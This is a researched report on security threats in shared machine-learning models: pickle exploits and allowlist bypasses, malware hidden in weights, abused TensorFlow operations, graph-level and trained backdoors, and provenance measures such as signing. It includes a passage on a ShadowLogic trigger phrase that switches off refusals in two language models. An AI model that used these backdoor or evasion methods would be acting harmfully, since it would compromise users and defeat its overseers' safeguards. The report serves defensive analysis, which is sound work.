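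*PickleBall* tested the system on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Both PickleBall and weights-only mode blocked all 84. ModelScan missed nine. But PickleBall failed to load 51 of the harmless models, and weights-only mode failed on 95:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
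| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For each library, weights-only mode loaded either all of the models or none. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models that weights-only mode could not, but failed on two MeloTTS models that weights-only mode could load, because they load another pickle when they make a prediction.

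YOLO accounts for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures because some YOLO files omit the library's name from the start of a class name, so the name in the file doesn't match the one on the list. This looks fixable. Other failures came from information that a publisher had added after creating the model and that the class definition doesn't mention.

The perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence because none of the 84 models was designed to defeat an allowlist. Researchers had found 82 of them on Hugging Face using scanners, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. An attacker who knew the list might combine approved functions in a harmful way. Each of PickleBall's lists allowed more than 750 imports, although most of the harmless models used only three to five. *PickleBall* acknowledges this risk and reports no known attack of this kind.

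PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to build a list and adds less than a millisecond to loading time, but using it requires some skill. The team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would work, and it took PyTorch's own entries from the weights-only list. The researchers hope that library maintainers will eventually generate the lists and publish them with each release, but until then few ordinary users are likely to use the tool.

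### ShadowPickle's test of five tools

In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues published ShadowPickle, an attack with three variants. In the first, the pickle calls a little-known PyPI package that can run commands. In the second, it calls a Python file that the attacker supplies with the model. Both require the victim to turn weights-only mode off. The third works with the mode on, but the victim must install a package that replaces `OrderedDict`, a standard Python dictionary type, with a copy that can also run code. The model file then calls `OrderedDict`, which is on PyTorch's allowlist.

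The team put each variant into 1,000 popular text-generation models, which made 3,000 malicious files, and collected another 3,000 models as harmless examples. They tested five tools, including ModelTracer, the dynamic scanner that Casey and colleagues had built:

| Tool | PyPI package, caught of 1,000 | Accompanying file, caught of 1,000 | Tampered package, caught of 1,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
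|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only mode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The two denylist scanners caught nothing because no file referenced a function on their lists. They also flagged no harmless models, but this is weak evidence that they rarely raise false alarms. The team had chosen models that Hugging Face's scanners, which include PickleScan, hadn't flagged.

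Fickling's perfect detection is no more informative, since it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. This may not contradict the 99% that Trail of Bits reported, because Pradhan and colleagues ran Fickling's general safety analysis and don't mention using the machine-learning allowlist that Trail of Bits had tested. When they added PyTorch's approved names to Fickling's list, it still flagged 2,374 harmless models and no longer caught any of the 1,000 malicious models that relied on the tampered package. It had apparently flagged them earlier for an ordinary import rather than for the attack.

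Weights-only mode missed 961 malicious models, all of them from the tampered-package variant. It caught 39 only because the inserted code happened to clash with a dictionary at the end of those files. After the team moved the code, the mode missed every one. ModelTracer did best overall, but it watches for a short list of system calls, so it missed payloads that only read a file. In some tests it also missed payloads that stay inactive inside a virtual machine.

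The team also uploaded a few samples to public sites. On Hugging Face, the tampered-package variant passed all five scanners. The site's own pickle scan marked the other two variants as suspicious because their imports weren't on its list of safe names. The other four scanners, including the commercial ones, passed both.

ModelScope, a repository run by the Chinese company Alibaba, raised no warning about the samples, and neither did GitHub. According to Pradhan and colleagues, neither site has a scanner designed for models. A third site, OpenCSG, has one, but it never scanned the upload. The researchers counted more than 150,000 models on each of the three sites. A visitor used to Hugging Face's labels could easily miss that a file with no warning on ModelScope or GitHub has not had this kind of check.

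### What the tampered package proves

The attack on weights-only mode works, but only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package. A package that can replace part of Python's standard library can already do harm without a model file, for instance when the victim next starts a program that uses the replaced part.

Splitting an attack between a package and a model file could still help it escape notice. The package contains no password-stealing code or server address for a package scanner to find, and the model file calls only a familiar function. A request to install extra packages is uncommon but wouldn't look strange, since Pradhan and colleagues found 31 lists of required packages among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

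An allowlist approves functions by name without checking that the code behind each name is genuine. The team proposes checking that approved standard modules come from the folder where Python normally keeps them. With that check, weights-only mode caught all 3,000 malicious models and still refused only 54 harmless ones. This would stop the attack as published, but an attacker with a package on the machine could presumably tamper with the check too, since it is also Python code.

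Weights-only mode had been bypassed before ShadowPickle, although Pradhan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first attack to do so. GitHub had published CVE-2025-32434 fifteen months earlier, and that attack needed only a malicious file, with no package to install first. The January 2026 memory flaw also came earlier, and it affected version 2.9.1, the one the team tested. ShadowPickle may well be the first attack to bypass the mode by replacing the code behind an approved name.

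### The price of refusing

Published figures for the share of harmless models that weights-only mode refuses range from 1.8% in the ShadowPickle test to 15.4% in *PickleBall*'s survey of repositories and 37.7% in its test of 252 models. These figures are compatible because text-generation models mostly contain plain arrays, while *PickleBall* deliberately tested libraries that add their own classes. People who download only language models can leave the mode on and hardly notice it, but those who work with YOLO or flair have to approve unfamiliar functions, rely on a tool such as PickleBall or give up the protection.

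Switching off the restriction is the easiest of these options. It takes one changed setting and works for every file, whereas approving functions takes judgement and may have to be done again for the next model. Library maintainers face the same choice with more at stake, since their users complain when models won't load but seldom complain about a missing check. JFrog warned that strict lists tempt developers to switch them off, which describes fairly well what happened with flair.

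Not every project does this. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, a change to Microsoft's software for running models, makes two of onnxruntime's loading programs prefer weights-only mode. The switch is simple for software that needs only the arrays. Publishers could spare their users the choice by saving a state dict or a safetensors file and leaving the custom classes in the library's source code.

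Pickle files already in circulation will take much longer to replace. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, according to *PickleBall*, and 21% offered only pickle files. New pickle files also keep appearing. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released large language models as safetensors, but some people who fine-tune and republish those models add a pickle file that records their training settings.

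## Payloads in weights and in the model's arithmetic

Safetensors and approved-function lists deal with code that runs while a model loads, but attackers can also use the weights and the computation graph. They can store malware in the weights as data. A computation graph can use the framework's own operations to read files or open connections. It can also include a few extra arithmetic steps that change the model's answer when a chosen input appears, and training can produce the same behavior through the weights alone.

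People tend to call all of these malicious models, but they have different targets. Hidden data and misused operations threaten the computer that runs the model. Triggers in the graph and backdoors in the weights instead corrupt the model's answers, which malware scanners were not designed to check.

### Data hidden in the weights

A weight is often a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight exponent bits set the rough size, and 23 fraction bits fill in the exact value. The last bits of the fraction hardly affect the weight. Flipping the last one changes it by roughly one part in ten million.

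Hiding data in such unimportant bits is a form of steganography, which people have long practised with the pixels of images. StegoNet, a 2020 system, applied it to neural networks. The space available is large. One bit in each weight of a model with 7 billion weights gives:

7,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 875,000,000 bytes, or 875 MB

The ransomware WannaCry takes up 3.4 MB, so it would fit more than 250 times. In practice, less of the space can be used without changing the weights much, because most models of that size come in 16-bit formats. Bfloat16, a common one, has only seven fraction bits, and flipping the last can change a weight by nearly 1%.

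In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote three of the four bytes in each weight they chose. They set the remaining byte, which holds the sign and most of the exponent, so that the new number stayed within the normal range for a weight. People often cite the paper for altering only the last bits, which is a less drastic change.

This works because large networks have more neurons than they need. The team trained AlexNet, a 178 MB image classifier, to 93.75% accuracy. Each neuron in one of its layers had 4,096 incoming weights, which could hold 12 KB of malware. The team could replace 2,285 of that layer's 4,096 neurons, hiding 26.8 MB, before accuracy fell by a percentage point. Freezing the altered layer and retraining the rest raised the total to 36.9 MB. When the team replaced every neuron in the layer, the model did no better than guessing.

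Small models can hold less malware before losing accuracy. MobileNet, at 13.6 MB, fell from 71.9% accuracy to 39.7% with WannaCry embedded in it, while VGG19, at 548 MB, lost no accuracy even with a 12.8 MB payload.

*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) overwrote the low-order bits of every weight instead of searching for suitable neurons, and still found room for a lot of data. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) extended this to more types of model and plotted accuracy against the number of bits overwritten. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (2022) reports the most extreme result. If the message is inserted first and training then adjusts only three bits of each weight, the other 29 can hold any data. Accuracy hardly changed when those bits were filled with random noise, structured data or 29 other trained networks.

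A file scanner sees only numbers. Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, where 58 antivirus engines raised no alarm. The engines had recognised the malware samples in their original form, but an antivirus signature usually describes a run of bytes, and this method breaks up the run by inserting another byte after every three. A statistical test would struggle too, at least with the lowest bits, because in a trained model they already look close to random. (Bytes appended after the weights are a separate trick, which leaves the numbers untouched.)

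### Why hidden data needs help

Malware hidden in a model's weights does not run by itself, because the framework only does arithmetic on the weights and does not execute them. Wang and colleagues assume that another program is already running on the victim's computer. That program must know which layer to read and in what order, reassemble the bytes, check them against a stored hash and run the result.

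An attacker who already has a program in place to extract the payload has already broken in. The model can then deliver more malware without attracting attention, which is useful in a long campaign. The alternative is to ship the extraction code with the model. Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022), in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, asked whether a model could deliver ransomware that security software would miss. However, a pickle scanner could detect extraction code in a pickle file, and a safetensors file has no place for such code.

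Hidden data is also fragile. Many people who run language models at home use versions with the weights rounded to eight or four bits, which discards the low-order bits and any data hidden in them. Fine-tuning, or training a downloaded model further on new data, shifts the weights slightly and can scramble the hidden data too. Wang and colleagues list both as countermeasures, along with pruning, the removal of unneeded weights.

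To destroy a hidden payload, a downloader could also overwrite the lowest bits of the weights with random ones, which should not hurt the model if the attacker could change the same bits without hurting it. This is less certain to work against MaleficNet, a later system that spreads the payload across many weights using a coding method developed to help radio messages survive noise.

### Operations that read files and open connections

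A TensorFlow graph can carry out an attack using only the framework's own operations, and TensorFlow's security documentation warns users that models are programs. *My model is malware to you* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an attacker could do this way.

Researchers began with the functions that TensorFlow stores in a saved model, which they call persistent functions. Because these are saved with the model, they will run on the victim's machine. TensorFlow 2.15.0 had 1,083 of them. The researchers classified what each could do with help from a language model, then used 20 to build four attacks, known together as TensorAbuse. One leaks a file, another reveals the victim's IP address, a third runs code, and the last gives the attacker remote access. All four run when the model makes a prediction.

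Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of them. Scanners look for the obvious operations. Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, warns customers about TensorFlow's standard file-writing operation and suggests avoiding the format where possible. But other operations with harmless-sounding names can have the same effect. One that prints messages can write them to a file, and one meant for debugging can send data to another computer.

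Nabeel and Starov (2025), of Palo Alto Networks, automated the search in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, a September 2025 conference paper that appeared online in January 2026. They gave a language-model agent the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0. For each function, the agent decides whether TensorFlow would save it with a model, looks it up in the documentation and on the web, and judges whether it could read or write files, or send or receive data. The agent then writes demonstration code. This code didn't always work, so the researchers recommend having a person check it.

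The researchers list seven functions that they confirmed by hand, but the paper doesn't establish how many the agent missed. They had no operation that starts a program directly, so their malware demonstration writes to a file that the computer will run later. This kind of attack would be much harder if the model ran under an account that can't write to such files, or in a container that the user deletes afterwards.

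### Why nobody can simply ban them

Harmless models use the same operations. A text model may read a vocabulary file to build the table that matches words to numbers, and TensorFlow's saved models contain operations for writing and reading their own weights. Ali and Case conclude that blocking the framework's legitimate functions is impractical.

Zhu and colleagues proposed checking how a model uses the operations that an attacker could exploit. Their approach finds these operations in the graph and inspects the file paths and network addresses supplied to them. It is ordinary for a model to read a vocabulary file in its own folder, but not the user's stored passwords. This test is sensible when the path appears in the graph as plain text, but weaker when the graph assembles the path from pieces as it runs.

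Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model to search the graph for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and then sending data out. They give no error rates, including how often this would flag a harmless model. They also advise running untrusted models in isolation, where the behaviour is easier to see. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports catching all four TensorAbuse attacks during prediction.

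### Lambda layers in Keras

Keras, now TensorFlow's simpler interface, gives attackers a more direct route because its Lambda layers hold the publisher's own Python code. According to Oligo Security, Keras saves that code with `marshal`, Python's internal format for compiled code, which is unsafe to load from an untrusted source.

The Milan test showed that scanners struggle to judge Lambda layers. Keras has its own protection, safe mode, which has been on by default since version 2.13 and refuses to load them unless the user allows it. Oligo Security then described a downgrade attack that saves the model in the older file format, where safe mode did not apply and the function would still run.

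Nabeel and Starov argue that Lambda attacks are becoming impractical as TensorFlow moves away from Lambda layers. That seems optimistic while people still load old files and use old versions of Keras. A safe mode for Lambda layers also does not stop TensorAbuse, which needs no Python function from the publisher.

### Triggers built from ordinary arithmetic

HiddenLayer announced the ShadowLogic technique on 10 October 2024 in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models*. ShadowLogic also edits the graph, but the operations it adds only do arithmetic and comparisons, so they can't access files or a network.

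HiddenLayer first tried it on ResNet, an image classifier that gives each of 1,000 categories a score and picks the highest. The researchers added a second path from the input to the output. This path checks the image for pure red pixels and produces 1 if it finds any and 0 if not. In simplified form, the score for the attacker's chosen category becomes:

final score = original score + (trigger × large number)

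If a picture has no red pixels, the trigger is 0, so the added term vanishes and the model behaves exactly as before. A red square in the corner makes the model always output the chosen category. The modified model labelled pictures of a German shepherd, a pair of binoculars and a parachute with this square as tench, a kind of fish. The original model classified the same altered pictures correctly.

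Some versions need no mark on the picture. One changed every "German shepherd" result to "Pomeranian", whatever the photograph looked like. In YOLO, which detects several objects at once, the researchers made the model stop reporting a person when a cup was in the same scene. Someone could trigger this by holding a mug in front of a camera.

A backdoor in a language model needs a small extra mechanism because the model produces text one piece at a time, and the trigger phrase is present only at the first step. HiddenLayer's backdoor in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, stores a marker in the memory that the model carries from one step to the next, so it can force the model to output a whole sentence. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a version for Phi-4, a later Microsoft model, that intercepts web addresses when the model calls outside tools.

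In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used a trigger phrase to turn off refusals in two language models. Before the change, Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused every harmful request in the test. Afterwards, with the phrase present, the attack succeeded on 62% of requests to Phi-3 and 70% of those to Llama. Responses took about 1.2% longer, too small a delay for users to notice.

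### What a scanner could look for in the graph

There is no suspicious function here to put on a denylist, because comparisons, multiplications and choices between two values all appear in benign models. Schulz and colleagues say they disguised the conditional step as matrix multiplication, but their description of the method also includes an explicit "if" operation around each change. This matters for detection because an unexpected "if" in a language model's graph is fairly easy to spot.

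The graph's structure reveals more than its individual operations. In the ResNet example, a path runs from the input almost directly to the output and bypasses the network. A check of the weights alone would find nothing, because the weights haven't changed. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the entire graph and comparing the hash with a public record of trusted releases. The hash comparison catches tampering with a known model, but it doesn't help when the publisher built the trigger into the original, or when someone has converted a clean model to another format, which changes its graph.

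HiddenLayer sells a scanner that it says can detect these backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) show the scanner detecting the backdoor they made themselves, but they give no error rates.

ShadowLogic needs a file format that stores a graph, such as ONNX, Apple's CoreML or TensorFlow's format, although HiddenLayer calls the technique "format-agnostic". A safetensors file doesn't store a graph. For most language models on Hugging Face, the sequence of operations comes from a library already on the user's machine, so an attacker would have to alter the library or persuade the user to run custom code. ShadowLogic is therefore mainly a problem for models that people have exported for cameras, phones and servers.

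### Backdoors learned in training

Training can produce the same behaviour with no change to the graph. Researchers at New York University demonstrated this in 2017 with BadNets. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training examples, gives them the wrong label and trains as usual. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label, and the association is spread across its weights. The model can be saved as a normal file in any format, including safetensors, and a file scanner finds nothing wrong with it.

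Ring and Divyanshu made one to compare with ShadowLogic. They took a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person, put a red square on 30% of the pictures of people and relabelled those as "not person". After training on this data they trained the model again on clean data, as a company adapting a downloaded model might:

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Backdoor success rate on images with a red square |
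|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph trigger | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph trigger, after clean training | 77.4% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Learned backdoor, after clean training | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Clean training removed the learned backdoor. Its success rate fell to 35.7%, close to the 36.2% that the original model scored on the same measure with no backdoor. The paper reports this only as a drop of more than half. The graph trigger was unaffected because training adjusts weights and does not change added operations.

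This learned backdoor was crude, lowering accuracy on normal images by nine points, which a careful buyer would have noticed. The experiment also covered only one small network. The result therefore doesn't show that learned backdoors are generally this weak.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how well a backdoor could be hidden in principle. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a loan-approval model, and the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

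In this definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier that answers +1 or −1, while a dishonest one produces such a classifier along with a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input *x* into a nearly identical *x′* that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

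The paper proves this in two settings. In the black-box setting, the examiner can run the model on any input but can't look inside. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether the small details of its input form a valid signature, and flips its answer if they do. To find even one input where it differs from the clean model, the examiner would have to forge a signature. The construction works for any classifier, and the backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

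The white-box setting matters more for repositories because people who download a model can look inside it. In this setting the examiner also gets the weights and the training data, and the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. These are random Fourier features, where training starts from randomly chosen waves, and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly on the real data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. These numbers look random but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, which is the key.

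HiddenLayer wrongly describes this work as relying on poisoned data or fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fail their test, because statistical methods published in 2018 can find the traces it leaves.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Both results depend on certain mathematical problems being hard. This assumption is worth rechecking, because AI systems overturned several well-known hardness assumptions in the autumn of 2026.

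| Construction | What the examiner can do | What has to be hard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, any classifier | run the model | forging digital signatures | stands |
| Random Fourier features | read everything | continuous learning with errors, a lattice problem | stands |
| Network with one hidden layer | read everything | sparse PCA, by way of the planted clique problem | no refutation as of September |

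The lattice problem came closest to being broken. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard task is to find short distances within it. At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind used in several new encryption standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had circulated for two weeks beforehand, including false claims that AI had broken the older RSA system.

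A panel of cryptographers reviewed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. Continuous learning with errors has no such algebraic structure, so it is most likely unaffected too, though CIRG doesn't discuss it.

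The case for the security of signatures is stronger. Breaking even the smallest version of the new lattice-based signature standard with Anthropic's algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. The proof also needs only one secure signature scheme, and some schemes don't rely on lattices.

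The planted clique problem is to find a group of *k* mutually connected points hidden in a random network of *n* points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (September 2026) confirms that nobody has an efficient method when *k* is much smaller than √*n*, and that the hardness of sparse PCA depends on this. The evidence that the problem is hard is indirect, because several broad families of algorithm fail on it but that doesn't rule out a new approach.

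In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. CIRG notes that researchers have already used this result to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time. The backdoor proofs assume only that no efficient algorithm exists, not the hypothesis itself, and these attacks are still far from efficient.

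### Looking for backdoors anyway

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a skilled attacker can build some backdoors in classifiers that nobody will find. They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but the theorem doesn't show that for all backdoors. The theorem's white-box half also doesn't cover language models. Most attackers would instead poison some data, which leaves traces.

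Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for such traces in language models. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them and, with suitable prompting, will repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts these fragments and tests them for the unusual patterns of attention and output that a trigger causes. It needs access to the weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger.

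It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It is less able to detect a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in a different way each time. A backdoor like those in the 2022 proof involves no poisoned examples, so the model would have nothing to memorise.

Defenders can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can stop small changes to the input from activating the backdoor. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make them larger. Another approach is to have the trainer prove mathematically that the training ran as agreed, with random numbers that the attacker didn't choose. This suits a customer who rents computing power, but on a public repository the publisher chooses the data, the method and the random numbers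 before anyone downloads the model.

### What has turned up in real uploads

Lambda layers are the clear case, since they carried the code in 15 of the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found.

There is little evidence that attackers have used hidden data or misused TensorFlow operations in real attacks. HiddenLayer wrote in 2024 that code-injection techniques, which it says include steganography and built-in functions, "have been observed in the wild", but it gives no example of either. EvilModel, TensorAbuse and their successors are all demonstrations by researchers.

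Ali and Case are the most likely to have caught a TensorFlow attack, because their scanner is dynamic. It flagged none of the 40,000 models they also scanned from ModelScope and Kaggle. They describe only two of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face as real-world malware. Fickling, which reads only pickle data, flagged 80% of the 41, so at least 33 were pickles and at most eight can have relied on something else.

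Graph triggers and learned backdoors are known only from laboratory research, but this is weak evidence that nobody has uploaded one. The large searches of Hugging Face looked for code or suspicious system calls, so they would miss a backdoor that only makes a model misclassify a German shepherd as a Pomeranian.

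## Verified publishers, signatures and imitation

A downloader who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor can still ask who trained it and whether anyone has changed it since. Hugging Face has a verified badge for organisations and a "Verified" label for individual commits, and a few publishers also cryptographically sign their model files. These measures help show where the files came from, but not whether they are harmless.

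### The verified badge

The badge on an organisation's page is tied to the organisation's internet domain, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. Hugging Face reviews each domain before the badge appears, according to a reply to KhalidF in the forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*. A badge therefore means that Hugging Face has accepted a link between the account and, for example, a company's email addresses.

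A missing badge is weak evidence that an account is fake. In another forum thread, *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a large research company complained that Hugging Face had approved one of the company's two accounts and denied the other, without sending any notice. The employee eventually found that deleting the domain from the settings and re-entering it started a new review.

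The security of a badged account also depends on its members. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) pointed out that any member with write permission could change every model the organisation owned. Organisations can require two-factor login, but this is a separate setting, so the badge doesn't show whether they do. Someone who steals one member's password may be able to upload malware under a genuine badge.

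### Signed commits

Hugging Face stores models with git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git checks that a person has permission to upload a commit, but it accepts whatever author name the person enters. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a commit in Elon Musk's name.

GPG, an encryption tool, lets authors prove that a commit is theirs. An author creates a pair of keys, uploads the public one to Hugging Face and signs commits with the private one. The site marks a commit "Verified" if the signature matches and "Unverified" if it doesn't. An unsigned commit has no mark, so one with a forged author name looks the same as a genuine unsigned commit.

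Very few commits to Hugging Face models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits made to 100,000 models in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those, or one in 6,800 of all commits, had valid signatures. The researchers couldn't determine why the other signatures were invalid, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them. Outsiders therefore can't check the "Verified" label for themselves.

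Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them in the same year. But about a quarter of those signatures were invalid, mostly because of expired or missing keys.

### Signing a model's files

A signed commit belongs to the history of one repository. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) worked with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer on a tool that signs the files themselves, so that people can check a model wherever they got it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard format that followed in June.

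The publisher does the first three steps and the downloader the rest:

1. Compute a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files.
2. Write the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key and publish the result as a separate file.
4. Check the signature against the expected publisher's public key or certificate.
5. Compute the hashes again from the downloaded files.
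6. Compare them with the manifest.

If anyone has altered the weights since, step 6 fails. If an attacker also edits the manifest to match the altered weights, step 4 fails because the signature is no longer valid.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. Anyone can create a key, so an imitator can sign a fake model and the signature will pass every mathematical check. The downloader has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. IBM, which signs its Granite models, has users enter the signer's email address when they check the signature. This works only if the user got the address from IBM rather than from an imitator's page.

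Keys can also leak, but publishers can avoid keeping a long-term key by using Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the model. Sigstore records the event in a public log that nobody can edit. A publisher who watches the log can spot signatures made by a thief or a rogue employee. But until someone notices, malware signed from a stolen account passes the same checks as the real model. A model that its own publisher has backdoored can also carry a valid signature.

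### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. The company signs each model just before publication, so the signature would not reveal earlier tampering. The catalogue also includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on Llama 3.1 shows that Nvidia published that copy, but a downloader has to trust that Nvidia received the right files from Meta.

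I found no system here that checks signatures by default.

 

Nvidia's deployment software, NIM, automatically compares checksums to catch damaged downloads. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure, in which the user looks up the exact version, downloads the model, the signature and Nvidia's certificate, and runs the OpenSSF tool. All three downloads come from Nvidia's service, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably replace them together, and only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

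IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 that it releases on Hugging Face, although it still calls signing experimental and leaves users to verify the signatures. Few other publishers seem to sign their models. The page for *modelvet*, a small free tool that looks for these signatures, describes them as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face" but gives no count.

OpenSSF proposes that hubs sign models automatically during upload, then check the signatures and display the result. This would probably raise signing rates as much as Maven Central's signature requirement did. But imitators' uploads would also be marked "signed", because imitators have accounts too. Users would still need to check the publisher's name.

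*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, which people often edit later. An attacker can change the unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Publishers can close this gap by using the OpenSSF format to sign the whole folder.

### The copy that people run

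Many people who run language models at home use a quantized copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, instead of the files the original developer signed. A third party has usually made this copy and published it as a GGUF file. Its bytes differ from the original's, so users can't check it against the developer's signature.

The third party could sign the GGUF file, but a dishonest one could also sign a backdoored version. Users need evidence that the small file came from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could get this evidence by repeating the conversion and comparing the results byte for byte. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable files, and none of those recorded enough information for this check.

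A score of zero was almost inevitable because the test required a record of the software environment, and GGUF has no field for one. Liu and Tsai's attempts to repeat some conversions are more informative. They chose four repositories whose publisher had released the full-precision weights and the calibration data. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of eight files. After supplying two missing details, the number format of each layer and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor.

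Most of the gap is therefore a documentation problem. Fixing the compiler setting made no measurable difference to the quality of the one model tested. But repeating a conversion only shows that whoever converted the model was honest, because any backdoor in the original weights would also be reproduced.

### The fake OpenAI repository

Imitators rarely need to get past publisher verification or signatures, because most visitors judge a page by how it looks. In 2024 Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned that people were registering Hugging Face accounts under the names of well-known organisations, and the most prominent case came in 2026.

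OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found a copy under an account called Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the description copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

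The script printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository. The function that fetched it had a name suggesting that it verified the files' integrity. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Macs and Linux machines, it failed silently. The attack didn't involve the weights or a pickle file, so the pickle scan could not detect it.

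The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of victims, which could be far smaller.

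Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. The repository names referred to popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that the site had disabled access.

A careful visitor could have noticed that the account was Open-OSS and not OpenAI, but the repository's first place on the trending list was much easier to see. The account could hardly have passed the email domain check for an OpenAI verification badge, but so many accounts lack badges that few visitors would have found its absence suspicious.

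### How cheaply popularity can be faked

People use download counts and likes as a rough substitute for inspection because they reasonably assume that one of thousands of users would have noticed a problem. Researchers rely on them too. Liu and Tsai, for example, used them to choose which repositories to study. But a download count measures requests to a server, which may come from the same person and may not lead to anyone running the model.

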